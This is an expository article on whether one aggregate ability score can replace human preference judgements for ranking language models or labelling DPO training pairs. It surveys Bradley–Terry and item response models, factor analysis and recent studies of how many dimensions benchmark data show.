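# Whether one ability score can stand in for preference across tasks and domains

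## What an ability score is and what it would replace

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. People who build, buy or study them often compare them by an ability score, a single number that summarises how well a model does on tests. If model A has a higher score than model B, does A give the better answer to every prompt?

An ability score cannot stand in for preference in every case, because the stronger model sometimes gives the worse answer. But people rely on milder versions of the assumption that it can, and those are harder to dismiss. A company may choose the model with the highest ability score, expecting its customers to like that model best. A researcher may collect answers from two models, label the higher-ranked model's answer as better without reading either, and train a third model on the result. A score good enough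 for the company's choice may not be good enough for the researcher's labels.

### From test results to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. An ability score combines results from many benchmarks into one number. One current example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test, in that it aims to capture a broad capability that is useful across many tasks rather than skill at any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the underlying method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A model needs at least four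 usable benchmark results to get an ability score. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The statistics come from educational testing, where the opening question has a clear answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, consider a test on which one trait accounts for all of a person's answers, and more of that trait always means a better chance on each item. The person with the higher estimated ability should then have a better chance on every item. People would like to assume nearly the same about language models, but whether the models meet these conditions is an empirical question. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable within its domain.

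The index also contains no preference data. It requires benchmark scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out benchmarks that rate models by head-to-head contests. Any match between the index and what people prefer is therefore an empirical finding rather than a result of how the index was built.

### Preference pairs and what people do with them

Many prompts, such as a request for a wedding speech, have no single correct answer, though most people could say which of two speeches they would rather give. A preference pair records such a choice as a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The label can come from a person, a language model acting as judge, or a rule. Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. By its own count, it had gathered more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

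The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each contestant a strength s. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and no finite gap gives 100%. Arena fits this formula to its votes to produce its leaderboard, so each strength there belongs to a whole AI model. The higher-placed model therefore loses some of its contests even on a leaderboard built only from preferences, and nearly half of them when the gap is small.

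The contestants can also be single responses. A reward model is trained on preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. In the standard method, described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the scores of the two responses go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model is adjusted until the formula assigns high probability to the marked preferences. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the fit, so a raw reward is not an absolute measure of quality.

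The same formula thus applies to both responses and models, and the substitution uses model scores in place of response rewards. Let r(x, y) be the reward of response y to prompt x. Readers' preference between A's response and B's depends on r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B), which varies from prompt to prompt and can change sign. Marking the higher-ranked model's response as chosen replaces this difference with the sign of s_A − s_B, which is the same for every prompt.

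Developers collect preference pairs mostly in order to train on them. The older route is to train a reward model and then adjust the language model, by reinforcement learning (a kind of automated trial and error), until its responses earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to make the following loss small across all the pairs:

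loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ] )

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more than the reference model does. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A judgement of quality enters the formula only through the choice of which response is y_c, so swapping the two labels would reverse the direction of training.

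Those marks are the expensive part. *Decentralized Arena*, by Yin, Zhou and colleagues, describes the human judges behind crowd-sourced leaderboards as "costly and slow", and in July 2026 Arena introduced automatic ratings to use while votes accumulate. AI judges are quicker but also cost money. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), puts the cost of having GPT-4o mark the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly published model, at about $10,000. An existing ranking can mark a million pairs at almost no cost, because each pair only requires looking up two numbers.

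### Three things the score could replace

An ability score might stand in for a ranking of models by preference, a judgement between two particular responses, or the direction in which training on pairs of responses moves a model. In an invented example to distinguish these uses, model A has a higher ability score than model B, and readers compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts from two domains.

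| Domain | Prompts | Readers prefer A | Readers prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Personal letters | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Both together | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The score gets the preference ranking right, but it is much worse at predicting single judgements. Readers choose A 65 times in 100, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.62. The rule "A's response is better" is therefore wrong on 35 pairs, including 21 of the 30 letters, where random guessing would be expected to do better. With no ties, the rule's accuracy between two models equals the stronger model's win rate, so it can't be high when the models are close. Where the errors fall matters for training. If the rule labels the pairs, a DPO run on the mathematics pairs would mostly push a model towards the answers readers liked, while a run on the letters would mostly push it towards the ones they liked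 less.

Even the overall order depends on the mix of prompts. With 30 mathematics prompts, 70 letters and the same win rates, A wins only 45 contests in 100. More generally, *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) defines agreement with preferences as a probability relative to a chosen collection of pairs, and pairs about mathematics and pairs about safety define different targets. There is commercial evidence that real models have such uneven profiles. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model most capable of answering it, and reports that one version took first place on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. If the best single model gave the best answer to every prompt, a router could at most have tied with it.

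### Good rankings from poor judgements

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models re-judge 4,000 Arena contests, each in both orders of presentation, and compared the verdicts with the original human votes. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly reproduced the human ranking of the nine models in the sample but agreed only weakly with the voters on individual contests. Each judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, so each put two of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. On individual contests, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for Haiku and 0.30 for Flash-Lite.

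Some of that weakness probably comes from the voters. Each contest has one vote from one person, who may have liked a response that most readers would reject, and Han and Kim could not separate this noise from errors that the judges share. In an Arena analysis they cite, the voter agreed with twelve AI judges only 60.6% of the time, even though all twelve had chosen the same response. So the judges may be better than their kappas suggest. A good ranking was not guaranteed either. GPT-6 Luna had a tau of only 0.17, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.67, which was lower than the smaller Haiku. Nine models is a small sample, but within it the bigger models were not closer to what people prefer.

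*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to explain why weak judgements can add up to a good ranking. When two contestants are nearly equal, either result is about as probable as the other, so a wrong verdict barely changes the estimated strengths. Errors on lopsided pairs distort them more, because flipping a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the size of the strength gap. In a simulation, Brocai and Becker built artificial judges that all picked the human's winner 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The more the errors fell on lopsided pairs, the worse the resulting ranking.

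The result was similar with real language-model judges, which compared school texts for readability. The small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But the resulting rankings were about equally good, correlating at 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ranking.

This works for rankings because scattered errors average out. It doesn't help someone who needs the individual verdict, and it fails when the errors lean one way, as with 21 of the 30 letters in the invented example. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a related problem for judges that must pick the best of several responses to one prompt. A judge's overall agreement can look strong because of what all the responses to a prompt have in common, even when it ranks those responses poorly.

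### Right judgements and odd training

Training can produce behavior nobody intended even when every mark is correct. Geng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, a small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. They then ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, so every mark was correct by this measure. The average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, although no response in the training data had more than three.

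The control runs make it fairly clear that DPO learns from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so the chosen response need not be good in itself. Plain imitation of the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4, reversing the marks lowered it to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use cheap marks, since two mediocre responses may be enough if the better one is usually marked as chosen. It is also worrying, because two models' responses differ in length, layout and tone as well as in quality, and all of those differences go into the same loss.

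Researchers mostly grade the reward models used in reinforcement learning by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly. The speed of learning depends on how far apart the rewards are, which accuracy doesn't measure. If all the responses that the language model is likely to write get nearly the same reward, the training objective is nearly flat, and the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the rewards' variance. A far less accurate reward model with well-spread rewards can produce the same improvement sooner.

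The proof of that last comparison covers a simplified language model, in which each possible response has its own adjustable number, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported it. Razin and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can give widely varying rewards to one language model's responses and nearly identical rewards to another's, so a reward model that works well for training the first may work poorly for training the second.

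## How latent-trait models find one ability or several

An ability score comes from a table in which each row is a language model, each column is a test item, and each cell is 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists tables of very different sizes: 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions; 134 by 500 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software; and 128 by 89 for Terminal-Bench, a set of system administration tasks. On tasks with many steps, a row is usually a model plus a scaffold, the program that supplies tools and recovers from errors, so an ability estimated from that row partly reflects the scaffold.

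Item response theory (IRT) is a family of formulas for the chance that a test-taker passes an item. That chance depends on the item's properties and on one or more latent traits of the test-taker, which the analyst infers from the pattern of passes and failures. Fitting one trait gives each test-taker a single ability score, while fitting several gives a score for each trait.

### From answers to one trait

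The simplest version, called the Rasch model or one-parameter logistic model, gives each language model i an ability θ_i and each item j a difficulty b_j:

P(model i passes item j) = σ(θ_i − b_j)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the item as the second contestant, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time.

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a_j, which sets how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones:

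P(model i passes item j) = σ( a_j (θ_i − b_j) )

With an ability one unit above the difficulty, the chance of a pass is 88% when a_j is 2 but only 62% when a_j is 0.5. The three-parameter model adds a floor c_j for guessing:

P(model i passes item j) = c_j + (1 − c_j) σ( a_j (θ_i − b_j) )

On a question with four options, random guessing makes c_j about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty then answers correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

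When discriminations are positive, each of the three formulas ranks the models in the same order on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* points out that a model strong in mathematics but weak in coding can break that order.

To see how answers turn into an estimate, suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a model passes the first two and fails the third. Under the Rasch model, the likelihood of an ability θ is the probability of exactly these answers:

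L(θ) = σ(θ + 1) · σ(θ) · [1 − σ(θ − 2)]

A very low ability makes the two passes improbable, and a very high one makes the failure improbable. The likelihood peaks at about 1.24, where the three pass probabilities add up to 2, the number of items the model passed. The estimate depends only on that total, so a model that passed the two hardest items and failed the easiest would also get 1.24. The 2PL weights each pass by the item's discrimination, so its estimate also depends on which items the model passed.

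Multiplying the three probabilities assumes local independence, which means that among models with the same θ, those that pass one item are no more or less likely to pass another. Benchmarks often violate this assumption. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes proof-writing tasks in which items from one problem family share a hidden structure, so a model passes or fails many of them together depending on whether it has the right trick. Ten such items provide much less information than ten independent ones, but the formula treats them as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

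Nobody knows the item difficulties in advance, so we have to estimate them together with the models' abilities. Joint maximum likelihood treats each ability as an unknown number and finds the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of results most probable. Marginal maximum likelihood treats abilities as draws from a population, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. Chen and colleagues explain one reason why psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, prefer the marginal method. With a fixed set of items, joint estimates of difficulty don't converge to the right values however many test-takers one adds, because each new test-taker adds another unknown ability. The two methods come to agree when there are many test-takers and many items.

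### Several abilities in one formula

The multidimensional model replaces the single ability with a list of d abilities and gives each item a discrimination, or loading, on each of them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, write it this way in their audit of a safety benchmark:

P(model i passes item j) = σ( Σ_k a_jk (θ_ik − b_jk) ), with k running from 1 to d

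A mathematics item with a long, complicated text might load heavily on mathematics and lightly on reading. Multiplying out the brackets combines the b_jk terms into a single constant per item. The b_jk can't be interpreted as separate difficulties for each ability, because no set of answers can determine how that constant divides among the abilities.

The formula also lets one ability make up for another. If an item has a loading of 1 on both of two abilities and a constant of 0, the profiles (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give an 88% chance of passing. The formula may therefore be wrong for an item that needs both skills. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative in which a test-taker who lacks even one required skill can pass only by guessing.

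Now take two invented models. Model A has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in history, and model B has the reverse. Every item has a difficulty of 0, a loading of 1 on its own subject and a loading of 0 on the other, so each model passes 88% of items in its strong subject and 50% in its weak one. Fitting the Rasch model, with one ability per model and the difficulties held at 0, gives these results:

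| Test | A's expected passes | B's expected passes | A's single ability | B's single ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mathematics, 10 history | 13.8 of 20 | 13.8 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 mathematics, 30 history | 23.8 of 40 | 31.4 of 40 | 0.39 | 1.30 |
| 30 mathematics, 10 history | 31.4 of 40 | 23.8 of 40 | 1.30 | 0.39 |

On the balanced test the two models tie, even though their chances of answering correctly differ on every item. Adding 20 history items puts B well ahead, and adding 20 mathematics items instead puts A ahead by the same margin, although neither model has changed. A longer test with the same mix would make the estimates more precise but no less dependent on the mix. If the fit also estimates discriminations, the imbalance tends to grow, because the single trait then reflects whatever most of the items have in common and items of the rarer kind get lower weights.

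### Why the dimensions have no fixed meaning

The two abilities in that example came with names. Dimensions estimated from a table do not, and an analyst can turn the axes without changing any predicted answer. Turning them by 45 degrees gives new numbers for the same models and items:

| | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's abilities | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Model B's abilities | (0, 2) | (1.41, −1.41) |
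| Loadings of a mathematics item | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Loadings of a history item | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The chance of a pass is σ applied to the sum of the products of each loading and its matching ability. For model A on a mathematics item, the sum is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 on the original axes and 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 2 on the turned ones. The other three combinations of model and item also have the same sum on both sets of axes.

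The interpretations are quite different, though. On the original axes, the models have separate abilities in mathematics and history, whereas on the turned axes they have the same overall ability, but A leans towards mathematics and B towards history. The first turned axis looks like a general factor, a single dimension on which every test loads positively, even though nothing in the example links ability in mathematics to ability in history.

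Exploratory fitting lets every item load on every dimension, and the analyst names the dimensions afterwards. Rotating the dimensions changes the loadings but not the number of dimensions or the predicted answers, so every rotation fits the answers equally well. The analyst usually picks the rotation that brings most loadings close to zero, because a dimension with a few large loadings is easier to interpret.

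Confirmatory fitting starts from a list of which items load on which dimensions and fixes all other loadings at zero. If the list is well designed, the zeros stop the axes from turning, since a turn would make them nonzero, as it did for the mathematics item above. Paquin and Jain (2026) chose this method in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* to study MMLU, an older, widely used exam benchmark. They argue that exploratory dimensions are a product of the analysis, whereas a structure written down in advance is a hypothesis that the data can reject.

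The list of abilities can be wrong. Paquin and Jain used the benchmark designers' division into scientific and technical subjects and all others. They acknowledge that this division puts college biology, which needs a lot of recall, with the scientific subjects, and formal logic, which needs chains of inference, with the others. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses a much finer list, tying mathematics items to 35 abilities and estimating each ability for 41 models. The fit predicted unseen items well, but this cannot show that the 35 abilities are distinct unless a fit with fewer abilities predicts less well.

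### Benchmark totals and the general factor

Many analyses start from totals instead of single answers, with one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis instead supposes that unobserved factors produce the scores. With one factor, and with every benchmark rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,

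score of model i on benchmark j = λ_j f_i + e_ij

Here f_i is the model's value on the factor, λ_j is the benchmark's loading, and e_ij is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. The course notes *Multivariate Analysis I* describe the first method as reducing the data to an overall index and the second as measuring a construct. IRT belongs with the second method, and Chen and colleagues treat it as factor analysis for categorical answers such as pass and fail.

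Factor analysis and principal component analysis can give different impressions of how much variance one number captures. Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. Their correlations are the products of the loadings: 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor accounts for 65% of the total variance, but the first principal component accounts for 76%, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. A large first component therefore overstates the general factor somewhat. Even with three unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and by chance for more in a small sample.

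The bifactor model separates what makes a model good at everything from what makes it good at, say, coding in particular. Every item loads on a general factor g and on one domain factor k:

P(model i passes item j) = σ( a_jg θ_ig + a_jk θ_ik + d_j )

The constant d_j sets how easy the item is. The domain factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another. Chen and colleagues discuss adding such traits to account for items that break local independence. The analyst usually has to know beforehand which items belong together.

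A related design places the general trait one level above the domain abilities, so it affects answers only through them. Venturelli, Gonçalves and Andrade (2020), in *Multidimensional Bayesian IRT Model for Hierarchical Latent Structures*, developed such a model and applied it to Brazil's university entrance exam. Each domain ability equals λ times the general one plus a remainder with variance 1 − λ². If every λ is 1, the test has one dimension, and if every λ is 0, the domains are unrelated. In a simulation with 500 test-takers and four domains of 45 items each, the true λs were between 0.80 and 0.95, and the estimates were within 0.04 of them. This is encouraging, but few AI benchmarks have 500 test-takers, and even fewer have 500 independent ones.

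Even when the general trait is strong, model rankings can differ considerably between domains. If two domains each have a λ of 0.9, their abilities correlate at 0.81. If those abilities are normally distributed, two models picked at random would rank in opposite orders in the two domains about 20% of the time.

### Testing the number of dimensions

Real answers never follow one trait exactly. Chen and colleagues observe that IRT models typically fail a test of overall fit when the sample is reasonably large, so in practice the question is whether a second dimension is big enough to matter. Faulty items can also look like a second dimension. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) point out in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that if a test measures a single trait, tested models that do better on one item should tend to do better on any other. A wrong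 answer key breaks this pattern even when no second ability is involved.

A further difficulty with AI benchmarks is that most have many more items than models, whereas school tests usually have many more people than items. Even the unusually large table in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) has 4,272 models and 13,232 items. Adding items doesn't make up for a lack of models. In the theory of joint estimation that Chen and colleagues review, the typical error in the item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of test-takers or the number of items, whichever is smaller. Hardy and colleagues warn that many model-based procedures can become unstable with 50 test-takers and 200 items.

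The second difficulty is that models descend from one another, while IRT treats test-takers as independent. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 leaderboard entries contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. When they split the entries randomly into halves and estimated item difficulties from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. The difficulties are clearly stable for this population, but the correlation is weak evidence about how a new family would behave, because random halves contain largely the same families.

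**Eigenvalues against random data.** An eigenvalue of the items' correlation matrix measures the variance along one principal component. Parallel analysis compares the real eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size that have no shared trait, and keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. This comparison matters most when few models take the test. If the items are unrelated, the largest eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(items / test-takers))². That is about 1.1 for 10,000 people and 40 items, but about 10 for the 81 models and 398 items in Stewart and colleagues' table. An old rule of thumb that counts every eigenvalue above 1 would find dozens of dimensions in random data of that size.

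Several eigenvalues above the cutoff from random tables are evidence against a single trait, but Stewart and colleagues rightly avoid inferring an exact number of dimensions from them. As Hardy and colleagues note, the usual correlation between two pass-or-fail items depends partly on whether they are equally difficult. Easy items can therefore cluster apart from hard ones even if one ability drives both. Twenty models derived from the same base model can also produce a large eigenvalue if they share its mistakes, and the cutoff doesn't account for this because the random tables treat every row as independent. Simulating tables from the fitted one-trait model would correct for differences in item difficulty but not for shared mistakes.

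**Prediction of held-out answers.** Another test is to hide some cells, fit the formula to the rest and predict the hidden answers. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the fitted formula gave the actual answer. Lower values are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.69. Extra dimensions almost always improve the fit to the visible cells, but they improve predictions of the hidden ones only if they capture a recurring pattern.

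Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers in each of five random splits. Adding a guessing parameter to the one-trait fit closed most of its gap to the fits with several traits, so a fair comparison needs to include that parameter. Hiding single answers also leaves the answers of related models visible. If a model's close relatives failed a hidden item, a second dimension that only identifies the family will predict the failure well. A stricter test would hide a block of items for a whole family, though with few families that leaves little data to learn from.

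**Information criteria.** AIC and BIC charge for complexity instead of hiding answers. With p parameters, n observations and maximum likelihood L,

AIC = 2p − 2 log L

BIC = p log n − 2 log L

and the fit with the lower value wins. Each exploratory dimension is expensive when the items outnumber the models. In a table of 81 models and 398 items, it adds 81 abilities and 398 loadings. Stewart and colleagues count 877 parameters per dimension, because they include a separate b_jk for each one. Only one constant per item affects the fit, so their criteria are too hard on the exploratory fits.

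It is also unclear what n should be in BIC. The penalty per parameter is 4.4 if the observations are the 81 models and 10.4 if they are the 32,238 answers, and neither figure accounts for models being related. Chen and colleagues add that the standard criteria are for fits that treat abilities as draws from a population, and that fits that estimate each ability as a free parameter need a different criterion. The classical likelihood-ratio test is also hard to use here, because its usual chi-squared distribution does not hold when one compares one trait with two.

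The last test checks for **differential item functioning** (DIF), using information that isn't in the table of answers, such as who built each model. An item shows DIF if equally able models from different groups pass it at different rates, so a difference in the groups' average ability doesn't count. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the groups' odds of passing within each band and pools the results. If 8 of 10 models from one developer pass an item and only 4 of 10 equally able models from another do, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, so the odds ratio is 6.

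DIF can be a symptom of a missing dimension. In the invented example, A and B have the same score on the balanced test. If one developer's models tended to have A's profile and another's tended to have B's, many items would show DIF between models with equal scores. Matching the models on mathematics ability alone would remove the DIF from the mathematics items. Detecting DIF requires some items without it to anchor the comparison, because if every item were harder for one developer's models by the same amount, the answers would look as if those models were less able.

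With few models, only large differences can be detected. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic in three ability bands, which leaves about 11 models per band. To limit false alarms from testing hundreds of items at once, they set a cutoff using 5,000 simulated tables without differential item functioning (DIF). The simulation treats models as independent, but real models from one developer share training methods, and Stewart and colleagues accept that this may inflate the DIF they found. Matching models on a narrower score can instead hide a real difference between developers, because that score is calculated from the same items being tested.

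## How many dimensions the benchmark data show

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and in most of the tables researchers have analysed, one dimension explains far more of the variance than any other. But estimates of that share range from about half to 90%, and counts of the dimensions range from one to five. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in models, tests and methods, so the studies conflict less than they appear to.

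### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early factor analysis of results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as school mathematics) and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

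The evidence for exactly three factors is fairly weak. One standard fit index was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.95, and 17 of the 29 models came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere. A second, Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced three similar factors. But comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so there could also be a general factor underlying all three.

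Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single score can't represent a change that raises one ability and lowers another. But few people judge a chatbot by how well it predicts raw text, so this trade-off may not matter much to most users.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger pool of models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 remained. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. Some of that gap exists because AI benchmarks are long, and long tests contain less random error. On the six shortest tests, the average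 fell to 0.63, still above the human range.

Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above four narrower abilities: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematics. That model failed because it gave two of the four abilities negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor didn't fit well either, even though parallel analysis had indicated one dimension. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor, which accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker second factor for the knowledge and reading tests.

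They reached this model after seeing the data, and they had to allow extra correlations between three pairs of tests to make it fit. The general factor is probably real, since larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models from the same leaderboard gave similar results. But its exact size depends on a narrow set of tests, because nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU. The failure of the four-ability model also shows that the categories psychologists use for people, or benchmark designers use for subjects, needn't match the ways language models differ.

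### Newer tables and a second dimension

Several analyses from 2026 repeat the main result on other data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis again supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing, and proposes supplementing them with tests of more basic cognitive skills.

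The number of smaller dimensions is less settled. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but as many as three dimensions exceed the cutoff set by random data. Using two dimensions, or more than three, sometimes predicted results better than using three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) keeps five factors, based on the same kind of comparison with random data.

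The cutoff falls as the number of models grows, so a large table can support five dimensions even when only one or two make a practical difference. Parallel analysis can also be wrong. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which it picked the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind its capabilities index, shows more clearly what a second dimension might mean. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights of similar size on benchmarks of science, coding, mathematics and games. The second is only borderline significant. It has large positive weights on tests of office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

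The author first read this dimension as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague looked at the same numbers and identified it as Claude. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the dimension was named "Claudiness".

Someone choosing a model to operate a computer could use the second dimension, because two models with the same overall score may differ on it. However, the statistical evidence is weak, and the five models at the top are closely related. Claudiness may reflect what one company worked on for a year or so, rather than a lasting division between two kinds of skill.

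### Whether the general factor is shrinking

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked how the general factor has changed as models developed. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). Among those 19, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

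Newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone makes benchmarks correlate. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected for each model's release date, the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but not all of it.

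Krakauer also split the models into four periods, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The four models in the last row are too few to show anything, although the result looks striking because it coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. When Krakauer shuffled the scores for the seven models of the third period, so that no benchmark was related to any other, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. With only four models, unrelated scores would reach it much more often. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in the last period.

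A better comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising in different things, which could be right, but a narrower range of ability among the models would have the same effect. Suppose every benchmark score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific part has a variance of 1. If the models differ widely, so that the general part has a variance of 4, the benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and the first of five components accounts for 84% of the variance. If the models are closely matched and the general part has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the first component accounts for 60%, even though no developer has specialised.

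Something like this may have happened in the real data. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room at the top for models to differ. On a benchmark where most models score above 90%, a large part of the remaining variation is noise, which doesn't correlate with anything.

Krakauer then removed the first component and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond were positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were negatively correlated (−0.80). Krakauer concludes that models gain in one area, such as knowledge, at the expense of another, such as code.

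The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The first component is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, and subtracting an average leaves remainders that add up to zero. If a model is above its own average on some tests, it must be below it on others. When the five remainders vary equally, their mean correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. So the negative values don't show that improving a model's knowledge makes its code worse. The groupings are more informative, because subtracting the average doesn't force those particular pairs together, but they come from 19 models.

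### Inside a single benchmark

Those studies used total scores, but the same question arises for single test items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used item response theory to choose questions suited to each model's level. They fitted the two-parameter formula to results from 102 models on six benchmarks, and also tried two to five traits for each benchmark. The extra traits didn't consistently improve the fit, so within one benchmark a single trait was usually enough.

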